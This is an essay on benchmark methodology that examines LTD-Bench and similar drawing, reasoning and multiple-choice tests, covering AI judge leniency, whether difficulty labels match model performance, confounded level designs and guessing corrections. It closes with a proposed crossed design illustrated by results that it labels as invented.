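When GPT-4.1 alone scores both levels, generation scores rise from Normal to Hard for three models and fall for the other four. When people score the Normal level and GPT-4.1 scores the Hard level, they rise for all seven. The change of scorer therefore accounts for much of the published finding that scores rise for six of the seven models. Even the three remaining rises are hard to interpret, because the rubric also changes between levels.

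The prompts also differ. The Hard prompt has the model list the object's features and plan the drawing in writing before it produces any code, while the Normal prompt has it write code straight away. Planning might help ordinary models more than reasoning models, which plan anyway. DeepSeek-V3 beats DeepSeek-R1 only at the Hard level, but one pair of models and 25 drawings are too few to show whether planning is the reason.

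The scores can't be compared across the levels, so a rise or fall between two levels doesn't measure the difference in difficulty between them. For example, these results don't show that a cat is easier to draw than a Q.

### A generous judge

*LTD-Bench* reports that GPT-4.1 gave slightly higher scores than people did but ranked the models in the same order. It concludes that GPT-4.1 is reliable enough for large-scale automatic marking.

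GPT-4.1 scored every model higher than people did at both levels, by an average of 14.6 points at Easy and 13.5 at Normal, which is more than "slightly" higher. The biggest differences were for the two weakest models on Easy generation. People passed 32% of Llama 3.3's drawings, while GPT-4.1 passed 60%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 82% and 88%. The gap between Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1-mini was therefore 50 points when people graded the drawings and 28 when GPT-4.1 did.

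Weak models probably gained most on the Easy drawings because they produced more bad drawings that the judge could wrongly accept. If GPT-4.1 passed everything that people passed, it also accepted 14 of the 34 Easy drawings by Llama 3.3 that people had rejected (41%) and 3 of the 9 by GPT-4.1-mini (33%), which are fairly similar rates. The pattern disappears at the Normal level, where DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o gained the most, at 19 points each. The failed Normal drawings that *LTD-Bench* prints include tangles of lines that even a lenient judge would reject, and weak models may have produced more of these.

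The claim about rankings is roughly right. The order holds except that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o swap places at the Easy level, and the top two models tie at the Normal level when GPT-4.1 does the scoring. The rankings may well be consistent enough for choosing the best model.

Agreement on the models' ranking isn't enough to locate a failure point, which depends on the scores themselves. With a threshold of 50%, and GPT-4.1's scores used for the Hard level in both cases, the human and GPT-4.1 scores in the table above give different failure points for four of the seven models. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 fail at Easy by the human scores but at Normal by GPT-4.1's. GPT-4o's failure point moves from Normal to Hard, and DeepSeek-V3, which fails at Normal by the human scores, has no failure point by GPT-4.1's.

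The same thing happened when Nedungadi and colleagues had two AI judges score drawings from 0 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. The judges ranked the eight models identically, but one scored them 0.9 points higher on average. Three models averaged above the pass mark with the stricter judge, and seven did with the more lenient one. A judge can also exaggerate a gap. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an AI judge and one human rater broadly agreed on which versions of some computer code were more useful, but the gap between the versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay marking, likewise concluded that a judge's severity matters when people use its scores as absolute measures.

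In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked their judge more thoroughly. Ten raters with professional art backgrounds ranked 1,200 pieces of pixel art, 12 for each of 100 tasks. The researchers compared each rater's ranking, and the judge's, with the average ranking of the other nine raters. The judge agreed with that average more closely than three of the ten raters did. This strongly supports using the judge to rank models. But the raters only put the drawings in order, so their rankings can't show whether a score of 80 out of 100 is too generous. To locate a failure point, a benchmark needs people to mark drawings against the judge's pass standard.

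GPT-4.1's scores may be biased towards GPT-4.1-mini, a related model, which came first at the Hard level, where no person checked the scores. GPT-4.1-mini also came first in the human annotators' scores at the other two levels, so bias isn't needed to explain its lead, though it could have affected the size.

### What the drawings reveal

For all its trouble with levels, *LTD-Bench* does make errors visible. One Easy item asks for the character ">" in a grid of five rows and three columns. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B all failed it, and the designers report that models often drew the mirror image instead:

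```
Correct      Mirrored

1 0 0        0 0 1
0 1 0        0 1 0
0 0 1        1 0 0
0 1 0        0 1 0
1 0 0        0 0 1
```

The two grids agree in 9 of their 15 cells, so partial credit by cell would give the mirrored answer 60%, while a strict judge would give it zero. A reader can see from the picture, but not from either score, that the model got the shape right and the direction wrong.

Similar mistakes turned up with other characters. Models drew an L instead of a J, and QwQ-32B drew a W upside down. At the Hard level, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and QwQ-32B all got the clock wrong. The designers think that models easily understand what 9:30 means but fail to turn it into the right positions for the hands. These are selected failures, and *LTD-Bench* doesn't count how often each kind occurs, so they don't show which mistakes are most common.

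The designers also suggest that the drawings could show how closely models are related, though they call this analysis preliminary. GPT-4.1-mini and two models from the Qwen2.5 family drew the same objects, and an AI judge compared the styles of the drawings for the 22 objects where all three produced an image. It picked the two Qwen models as most alike 12 times, picked a pair that included GPT-4.1-mini 3 times, and found all three different 7 times.

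The most useful numerical result is the gap between generation and recognition. GPT-4.1-mini scored 85% on Easy generation and 39% on Easy recognition, so it could usually draw a letter in a grid but usually couldn't name one already there. Its average of 64% doesn't describe either ability. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest average, at 72%, but GPT-4.1-mini drew better at all three levels, so someone who used the average to choose a model for drawing would pick the wrong one.

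*LTD-Bench* suggests that reasoning before answering improves recognition but not generation. Its cleanest comparison is between Llama 3.3 and a version of the same model trained further on DeepSeek-R1's output. The extra training raised recognition from 15% to 33%, about 13 more correct answers out of 72. Generation fell from 37% to 34%, a difference of about three drawings out of 111. The designers suspect that long reasoning leads models to overthink tasks they lack the basic ability to do.

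The recognition gain looks real, but the conclusion about generation is too strong. In the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 leads DeepSeek-V3 by 8 points in generation and 24 in recognition. Later drawing tests found clear benefits for some models, so whether reasoning helps a model draw seems to depend on the model. *PlanarBench* (2026) asked models to draw planar graphs, which are networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.5 out of 199 without extended reasoning and 95.5 with it, while GPT-5 gained nothing from more reasoning. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash rose from 62.6 to 75.0 out of 100 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and GPT-6 Astra, which was already strong, gained about three points.

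### Newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and the field has advanced since. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use them through its programming interface at that time. These include the judge, GPT-4.1, and two of the models tested. If GPT-4.1 becomes unavailable, testers will have to mark new models with a different judge, and they could easily mistake a more lenient judge's higher marks for progress.

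Similar tests suggest that the best models now draw much better. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, informally tests models by having each one write SVG code for a pelican riding a bicycle. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's pelicans with those of three GPT-5.6 models at different reasoning settings. Willison found the comparison "surprisingly useful". As with *LTD-Bench*, readers can judge the pictures for themselves.

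In the formal tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 83.8 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, but nine of the ten human raters put it first too. Unlike in *LTD-Bench*, the models could run their code, look at the result or a text version of it, and revise. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 65.5 with these tools but only 18.6 when it had to write out the whole picture in one reply. GPT-6 Astra still scored 76.9 under the same restriction, so its skill doesn't come mainly from the chance to correct mistakes.

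The closest successor to the Easy level is a separate benchmark, also called *PixelBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Models drew 100 things, such as a mushroom or a rocket, by writing a short list of colours and then a grid of numbers that assigned a colour to every cell. The grids had 16, 32 or 64 cells on each side, far more than a letter K needs. A separate program then tried to pick the right label for each picture from a list of 500. It succeeded for 91% of GPT-6 Astra's pictures, 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 53% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

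The models were much worse at reading such grids. Given only the colours and numbers as text and a choice of ten answers, GPT-6 Astra was right 67.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.5%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. The drawing and reading scores are not directly comparable, because the models drew simple icons of their own design but read grids made from photographs, which are harder to recognise. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the one between GPT-4.1-mini's 85% and 39%.

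## Do levels labelled easy, medium and hard really run in that order for models?

On *LTD-Bench*, all seven models recognised characters better at the Normal level than at the Easy level. Some other graded benchmarks have similar reversals, but many do not. Difficulty labels have mostly matched the order of model scores where harder items contain more of something the model has to handle, such as shapes or nested curves.

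### The ordering check

A set of levels is sound only if measured difficulty rises with labelled difficulty. For a single model, this means that its score never rises from one level to the next harder one, a pattern called monotone ordering. Most of the models tested should show this pattern individually, because an average can hide models that don't. Suppose four models each score 5 points higher on Hard than on Easy, and a fifth scores 60 points lower. The average falls by 8 points from Easy to Hard, even though the labels are in the wrong order for four of the five models.

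A pass on this check can also be uninformative. A model that scores zero at every level passes, as does one that solves everything, because neither does better on a harder level. A model can also pass by chance. If three levels are equally hard, its three scores can come out in any of six orders, so roughly one model in six will show a steady decline. The tester therefore needs to look at how far scores fall, as well as whether they fall.

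### Where the labels fail

Pall (2026) introduced IndiaFinBench in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*. It is a set of 406 questions about rules issued by India's central bank and its securities regulator, which the model answers from a given passage. The difficulty labels follow the number of reasoning steps. Easy questions need one step, Medium ones combine several clauses or need a calculation, and Hard ones involve several regulations or complex arithmetic. Pall tested twelve models, and the table gives the results for seven of them.

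| Model | Easy (160 items) | Medium (182 items) | Hard (64 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5% | 74.7% | 81.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.5% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

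Only three of the twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, score lower on Medium than on Easy and lower again on Hard. Seven score higher on Hard than on Easy. If the labels meant nothing, about two of the twelve would still show a steady decline by chance, and three is hardly more than that.

Even one of those three is doubtful, because Pall attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline to the scoring, which compares the text of each answer with a reference answer. The model scored 76.1% overall by this method, but 94.8% when another AI model judged the same answers.

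The Hard level has only 64 items, so one question moves a score by 1.6 points and a reversal as small as Kimi K2's isn't meaningful. Llama 3.3's rise of 11 points is harder to dismiss. If Hard questions really lowered models' scores by 10 or 15 points, most of the twelve models would probably show a drop.

Pall suggests that Hard questions, despite needing more steps, usually state their cues openly in the text, while a Medium question often depends on one subtle qualifying clause. A model that tracks long passages well may find it easier to follow the longer chain of steps than to notice such a clause. This explanation is plausible but untested. The mix of question types may matter too. One type asks whether two passages contradict each other, and the right answer is "no" for 53 of the 62 questions. A model that always answered "no" would score 85.5% on them, so a level with more than its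 share of these questions would look easier than it is.

*DrawingBench* (Kim and Ryu, 2025) found a milder reversal in a drawing test. Four language models drew on a blank canvas by listing mouse movements and clicks, without seeing the result. A program scored each drawing mainly by the share of criteria it met, such as the right colour or position. Models that scored below 0.9 received a list of their errors and unmet criteria, and tried again.

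| Level | Tasks | Example | First attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 112 | A red circle in the centre | 0.944 | 0.963 |
| Medium | 97 | A house with a triangular roof | 0.925 | 0.958 |
| Hard | 21 | Squares in the corners | 0.923 | 0.973 |
| Very Hard | 20 | An 8×8 checkerboard | 0.816 | 0.869 |

After feedback, the Hard tasks had the highest score of all. Kim and Ryu trace this to clearer instructions. Hard tasks had 4.2 explicit constraints on average and Medium tasks 2.8, and every Hard task specified positions, compared with 62% of Medium ones. (Clarity is relative, since their example of a Hard prompt, "Draw 4 squares in each corner of the canvas", could mean four squares or sixteen.)

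However, the instructions were just as clear on the first attempt, when Hard tasks scored no higher than Medium ones. If clarity is the reason, it probably works through the feedback, since a program can report exactly which corner the model missed but can give less feedback about a house.

Chance could easily produce a lead of 0.015 on 21 tasks, so the reversal may not be real. The scores are also averages over four models, so they don't show how many of the models showed the reversal. The evidence is firmer that the first three levels barely differ and only Very Hard differs clearly from the rest, so the four levels in *DrawingBench* are effectively two for these models.

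### Where the order holds

The drop between levels is much larger in *CurveBench* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026). A model that can read images is given a hand-drawn picture of closed curves that never cross, some of them inside others. It must write out which region lies directly inside which, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The Easy level has small arrangements, and the Hard level has polygons, imitation contour maps, mazes and densely packed curves.

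| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.9% | 12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, 16,384 tokens | 21.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, 8,192 tokens | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Mohseni and colleagues report 15 runs at both levels, counting different versions and settings of the same model separately. Scores fell from Easy to Hard in 13 of them. The two exceptions were both close to zero, and the last two rows of the table help explain one of them. With a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. With twice the limit, it did better on Easy. The model had probably been running out of tokens before it could answer, so the reversal came from the test setup rather than from the labels.

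Labels that people assign by judgement can also match the order of difficulty for models. *TURTLEAI* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2026) contains 823 hand-labelled tasks in which a model is given a geometric picture and writes a Python program that moves a pen to reproduce it. Easy pictures show a single shape, Medium ones combine shapes using at least one transformation, such as a rotation, and Hard ones involve several complex transformations. Every model compared across the three levels did best on Easy and worst on Hard.

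The definitions of the levels may not explain this order, though. Wen and colleagues also sorted the pictures by type, and pictures that combined different transformations were not always harder than those with just one. Spirals were the hardest type for every model. They need a long series of steps, each depending on the last, and that may matter more than the number of transformations.

A claim that the levels are in order can also rest on very little data. For *ShapeCodeBench*, Kumar (2026) generated 150 pictures of circles and squares, 50 at each of three levels. Easy pictures have one to three separate shapes, and Hard ones have six to ten, with overlaps. The system must write a program that reproduces the picture pixel for pixel. Kumar reports that the rate of exact matches falls from Easy to Hard for every system tested.

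Three of the six systems had no exact matches, so their scores could not fall from Easy to Hard. These were a baseline that always submits an empty program and two runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Two runs of GPT-5.5 got four and three of the 150 pictures right. The best system, a conventional image-processing program, had 13 exact matches, all on Easy pictures. These results show that Easy is easier than the other levels, but they can hardly separate Medium from Hard.

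Kumar also gave partial credit by measuring how much the black areas of the original and the copy overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.85 or better, and Kumar describes the language models' overlap as roughly flat across the three levels. The same drawings' scores therefore follow the labelled order with exact match but differ little between levels with partial credit.

All these tests compare models at one moment. Sequeira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Handcrafted to Generative*, tested whether the order of difficulty stays the same after a model improves greatly. They trained an image generator, not a language model, to draw icons for Amazon's Alexa+ devices. The icons have thick lines and appear on a small screen, so lines drawn too close together merge. Training raised the share of legible icons from 15.7% to 58.7% over 1,000 subjects.

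Sequeira and colleagues grouped the subjects by complexity, from simple shapes such as a canoe to dense ones such as a pipe wrench with jaws and teeth. Every group gained at least 33 points, and the groups kept their order. The researchers don't give each group's pass rate, so the size of the gaps is unknown. The order has a physical cause, since every extra line takes up space on a screen whose size training can't change.

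### Why people and models disagree

Most labels describe difficulty for people. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tested how well such labels match difficulty for models, using 500 problems from the MATH dataset. They applied item response theory to the results of 140 models to estimate each problem's difficulty, then compared the estimates with the human levels from 1 to 5.

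The typical MATH problem got harder for models at each successive level. The difficulty estimates also became more spread out at higher levels, so a level 5 label is less informative about any single problem than a level 1 label. There were exceptions within subjects, at level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. Some of the spread may come from the labels, because Hendrycks and colleagues set the levels relative to each subject. The levels are a fair guide to the difficulty of groups of problems, but a weaker guide for individual ones.

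Difficulty for students and difficulty for models matched less well on exam questions. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took questions from four exams that had been rated for difficulty in trials with real students. They compared those ratings with difficulty estimated from the answers of 21 models. The rank correlation was 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. It was about 0.3 for two tests of reading and writing, and only 0.13 for the US medical licensing exam.

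These low figures partly reflect how easy the exams have become for models. At least 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the medical questions, which leaves few differences in difficulty to compare. Li and colleagues also looked at the third of questions that students found hardest:

| Exam | Share of all questions that nearly all models solved | Same share among the hardest third for students |
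|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| SAT mathematics | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, questions that students found hard were barely harder for models. This is likely because many of them depend on rare facts, which are difficult for students to memorise but may have appeared many times in a model's training data. In mathematics, the questions that students found hard were clearly harder for models too. On these exams, a Hard label is much more likely to mislead than an Easy one. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3% on any of the four exams were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models.

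*LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that human difficulty ratings can be read from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a question. But the model may still solve problems that people find hard, and it may be unable to report the ratings when asked. When Li and colleagues asked models to estimate difficulty, the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. The estimates were also poor at predicting the models' own mistakes. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model had rated the one it missed as harder only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

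Letting a language model assign the levels is therefore risky. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site that grades its problems Easy, Medium or Hard. Of the 385 problems that LeetCode calls Hard, GPT-4o labelled 321 (83%) Easy and only 21 Hard. It also underrated problems inconsistently. After writing 385 new problems that were meant to be Hard, it labelled 384 of them Medium.

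GPT-4o had less information than the conventional statistical model it was compared with. Tabib and Deedar withheld numerical details from GPT-4o, such as the maximum input size, which often determines whether a simple program will be fast enough. The statistical model had those details and matched 86% of LeetCode's labels, compared with GPT-4o's 38%. But it also had each problem's acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that pass, which is already a measure of difficulty for people. The study tested only labelling, so it doesn't show which of these problems GPT-4o could solve.

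### Sorting items by how often models fail

If the labels are wrong, researchers can discard them and sort the items by measured difficulty instead. However, this can produce an order from easy to hard even when no real order exists.

Suppose four models each attempt 160 items, and every model has a 50% chance of solving every item. The items are all equally hard. By luck alone, the results will look roughly like this:

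| Models that solved the item | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 10 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 10 |

A tester now puts the 50 items that at least three models solved in an Easy level, the 60 that two models solved in a Medium level and the other 50 in a Hard level. The average success rates are 80%, 50% and 20%, a decline that looks convincing but is entirely noise. "Models fail more often on harder items" is now true by construction, because the tester assigned items to levels by how many models failed them.

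Sorting with one set of results and testing with another avoids this. A fifth model not used in the sorting, or the original four models on new attempts, would score about 50% at all three levels, which would reveal the mistake.

Real items differ in difficulty, so some of the new order would remain under such a test. But the order would still depend on which models were used to sort the items, as the *EIP* results showed. Items sorted into levels using today's models could need sorting again when better models arrive, and scores from before and after the change would not be comparable.

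Sorting questions by model results also makes faults in the benchmark look like difficulty. On IndiaFinBench, a model that answers "19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million) can lose the mark because the reference answer is "Rs. 19,000 crore". Under this scoring, the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill made 99 errors outside the contradiction questions, but an AI judge accepted 93 of those answers as correct. The judge makes mistakes too, but many of the 99 errors were probably differences in format. Sorting the questions by these scores would move those with awkward answer formats towards the Hard level and rank any with a wrong reference answer as the hardest.

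All twelve models solved the same 143 of IndiaFinBench's 406 questions, and none solved 5 others, so these results can't rank the questions within either group by difficulty.

The new levels would also explain less. Unlike "items that most models failed", "six to ten overlapping shapes" describes what a model has to cope with and lets a designer make more items like it. Measured difficulty is therefore more useful for checking the designer's labels than for replacing them. Pall kept the original labels and reported that they didn't work, which gives other researchers something to test. To test whether subtle clauses make a question hard, a designer could write new questions that need the same number of steps but have more or fewer such clauses, and try them on models that weren't in the first study.

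## What should change between levels, and what should stay the same?

To attribute a drop in scores to one demand, the designer has to raise only that demand between levels and keep the output format, instructions, type of answer, scorer and chance of guessing the same. If two of these change together, the designer can't tell which one caused the drop. Varying only the subtle clauses in IndiaFinBench questions would follow this rule.

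*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tested whether the language a simulated user speaks affects an AI agent's results. The effect went in opposite directions on retail and airline tasks. Because the airline tasks also had different content and tools and were harder overall, the study could not identify the cause of the reversal.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) varied only the answer format. Models attempted the same 670 problems twice, once by choosing among four options and once by writing a program that calculated the answer. The testing software also stayed the same, so the gap between the two scores measures the effect of the format. Multiple choice overstated the models' ability, even after a correction for lucky guesses.

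Raising a single parameter between levels limits what a benchmark can test, because it only gives a model more of what the task already contains. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, for example, doesn't test whether a model knows what a cat looks like. Levels that use different kinds of tasks, like those in *LTD-Bench*, test more abilities, but a drop in score between them has several possible causes.

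A crossed design recovers some of that breadth. It varies several demands in one benchmark and includes every combination of their levels, so a tester can compare items that differ in only one respect.

### Following a line

*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) is a test of this kind for models that can read images. Each picture shows one continuous line with a coloured marker, such as a red square or a brown star, at every corner. The prompt names the starting marker, and the model must list all the markers in the order the line reaches them.

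Four things vary separately:

- how often the line crosses itself, from 0 to 12 times
- its tortuosity, which is its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends
- the number of vertices (the corners with markers)
- whether there are distracting lines nearby

There are 6,192 pictures without distracting lines and 6,200 with them. The answer format and scoring are the same throughout. The program that draws the pictures keeps the markers from overlapping, so overlap doesn't make complicated paths harder to read.

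Results for five of the test setups, on the pictures without distracting lines, were as follows.

| Model | Whole list correct | Markers in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 82.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2% | 41.9% |

Crossings were the main source of difficulty. In a regression that pooled the models, they lowered the share of correctly placed markers by 15 to 34 points. Petrova and colleagues report much smaller effects for tortuosity (2 to 14 points) and the number of vertices (2 to 6). Distracting lines reduced accuracy less than crossings did, but their effect accumulated as the model passed more of them.

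The researchers also looked at where in the list the mistakes began. Accuracy was fairly stable up to the first crossing and dropped sharply at the crossing, where the model has to pick the right continuation. This is better evidence than the regression alone because it links the errors to the feature that is supposed to cause them.

Crossings don't explain all the errors, though. On paths that later crossed themselves, Claude Opus 4.6 got the whole stretch before the first crossing right 74.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for equally long stretches of paths with no crossings. The model had not reached a crossing in either case, so something else must make the pictures with crossings harder, and it may be that they are more cluttered.

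Even a careful design leaves some confounds. Paths were easier for models to follow when they ran in a familiar reading direction, such as left to right, so Petrova and colleagues added the path's overall horizontal direction to their regression. The effect of crossings hardly changed. They also could not make paths with every combination of crossings and tortuosity, presumably because a nearly straight line can't cross itself a dozen times. Finally, the prompt changed slightly for pictures with distracting lines, telling the model to ignore them, so the study measured how those lines affect a model that has been warned about them.

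Missing answers are a bigger problem. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted 480 of the harder pictures. It gave a final answer for 84.4% of those with 13 markers but only 45.0% of those with 17. When it did answer, it was right 97.0% and 94.4% of the time, respectively. These accuracy figures probably overstate its ability, because the unanswered pictures may have been the hardest. Even so, most of the decline in correct answers came from replies that never reached an answer.

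### Edges or vertices?

*PlanarBench* separates two kinds of difficulty in a text-only task. The model receives a list of connections (edges) between lettered points (vertices), such as A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, and must draw the network out of letters, dashes, vertical bars and slashes without any lines crossing. Tests of this kind usually measure difficulty by the number of vertices, but each edge adds a requirement the drawing must meet along with all the others.

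The test set has 199 networks, consisting of every connected network with two to six vertices and 71 of the 646 with seven. A program checks each drawing and gives full marks for a correct one with straight lines, and half marks each for workable positions and for correct connections along bent lines.

The average score on a network across 91 model setups had a correlation of −0.85 with the network's number of edges and −0.47 with its number of vertices, where −1 would mean a perfectly regular decline. Among networks with the same number of vertices, the correlation with edges was still −0.80. The correlation with vertices when edges are held constant, calculated from these figures and the number of networks of each size, is only about −0.03. Vertices therefore seem to matter mainly because larger networks tend to have more edges.

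| Edges | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 5 | 12 | 26 | 43 | 21 | 3 |
| Average score | 55.0% | 46.4% | 36.4% | 16.3% | 5.1% | 1.0% |

This separates the variables statistically rather than through a fully crossed design. The test takes networks in the order of an existing catalogue, and its seven-vertex networks have at most 12 edges, although 15 are possible. The largest networks in the test are therefore unusually sparse, which probably weakens the plain correlation with the number of vertices. *PlanarBench* suggests a more balanced sample as future work.

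GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest, with 159.5 out of 199, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 151 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 144. Most models with fewer than 30 billion parameters scored below 25. All the models date from December 2025 or earlier.

*PlanarBench* acknowledges that each extra edge also gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Some of the decline would therefore occur even if the tenth edge were no harder to draw than the first.

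### Ten additions are not one hard sum

Zhou and colleagues use the term "amalgamation" for making an item harder by bundling many easy parts into it. Their example is an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, will pass the exercise about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

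Another model might also score 60% on single sums such as 3/7 + 5/11. That sum requires a common denominator, and none of the ten additions do. A model that fails it may lack a skill, while a model that fails the bundle may have made just one slip in ten additions. Scoring the ten additions separately would bring the score back to 95% and keep the two kinds of failure distinct.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) grouped multiple-choice questions about the same long passage, merged their options into one list and asked models to match an answer to each question. When the groups grew from three questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy on individual questions fell only from 70% to 64%. If accuracy had stayed at 70% and mistakes were independent, the share of groups entirely right would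 still have fallen from 34% to 12%, so most of the drop comes from requiring more correct answers per group.

Bundling problems can affect accuracy even when each problem is scored separately. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) put several problems into one prompt and scored each on its own. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was 96.2% both singly and in groups. On AIME 2024, grouping the problems lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 52.5%. Because a mistake on one problem cannot lower the score for another under this scoring, hard problems must interfere with each other in some way. Pan and colleagues attribute much of this to models reasoning at needless length. Designers who want to measure mathematical skill should therefore also keep the number of problems per prompt fixed.

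The same arithmetic offers a rough check on *PlanarBench*. If models failed only through independent slips on equally hard edges, each model's success rate with ten edges would be the square of its rate with five. The average for all the models would then be at least 21.5% (0.464<sup>2</sup>), because an average of squares is never lower than the square of the average. The actual average was 5.1%. Half marks make the comparison inexact, but it suggests that individual edges become harder to place as a drawing fills up. The medium may be part of the cause, since text characters allow lines in only a few directions and some networks that are easy to draw on paper are awkward to draw in text.

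### The chance of guessing

Guessability is the chance of getting an item right without knowing the answer. A model that picks at random scores 25% on average with four options and 10% with ten. If a benchmark offers four options at its easy level and ten at its hard level, this model's average score drops by 15 points between them, even if the questions are no harder.

The effect is smaller for models that guess less often. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random from *n* options on the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

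| Share of answers known | Score with four options | Score with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 60% | 70% | 64% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 91% |

Rearranged, the formula estimates the share of answers known as (score − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*). This correction can change the meaning of a result. *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a test of how well models understand audio, asked the same 177 questions with three options and with ten. Audio Flamingo 3 fell from 51.4% to 37.8%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 43.5% to 38.9%. *MMAU-Pro* concludes that having ten options made the questions substantially harder. After the correction, however, Audio Flamingo 3 rises from 27% to 31% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 15% to 32%, so fewer lucky guesses would be enough to explain both drops in the uncorrected scores.

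Extra options can also lower scores by far more than the drop in lucky guesses explains. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) took existing five-option exam questions and added five options to each, borrowed from other questions in the same subject. On 981 questions, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. By the formula, fewer lucky guesses account for less than one point of that fall.

Many of the borrowed options may also have been correct. If a question asks which animal is not a mammal, a borrowed "salmon" can be as right as the original "lizard". Of the 115 questions that the model got right with five options and wrong with ten, it chose a borrowed option on 102. The drop was 24.4 points on questions that appeared to ask for an exception or something untrue, and 5.9 points on the rest. Bayram therefore doesn't present the ten-option scores as a better measure of knowledge. The order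 of the options also changed, so the larger number of options may not explain the whole drop.

How plausible the wrong options are may matter more than how many there are. Eltahir and colleagues kept their long merged lists but replaced every wrong option with the correct answer to a question from another group. All eleven text models then did at least as well on the passage questions as with the usual four options, even though a random guess was much less likely to be right.

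The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks blindly, but real models often do something in between. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) measured accuracy with between 2 and 35 options and found that, in two specialised models, the odds of a right answer were inversely proportional to the number of wrong options raised to a power between 0.68 and 0.88. Under this pattern, a model that scores 90% with four options would score between 77% and 81% with ten, while the guessing formula predicts 88%. Using the same number of options at every level, and writing the wrong ones in the same way, is safer than correcting the scores afterwards.

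### Grids and curves, redesigned

A test based on *LTD-Bench* could follow the rule by using the same 20 letters at every level. The model would always answer with a list of strokes, each with a start point, an end point and an amount of bend, and the same program would always turn the list into a picture. The same people would mark every picture as a pass or a fail, without knowing which model drew it or what the other conditions are.

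The task varies in how the model may draw and in how many letters it must draw. In the grid condition, all points must have whole-number coordinates on a small grid and all strokes must be straight. In the curve condition, points can lie anywhere and strokes can bend. The model draws either one letter or three letters in a stated arrangement, such as a K above a Q with an L to the right of both. A picture of three letters passes only if all three are readable and in the right place.

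This gives four combinations. The results below are invented. The last column is the rate for one letter, cubed, which is the rate that bundling alone would produce if the letters were chosen at random.

| | One letter | Three letters | Three letters, from bundling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 90% | 72% | 73% |
| Curves | 80% | 30% | 51% |

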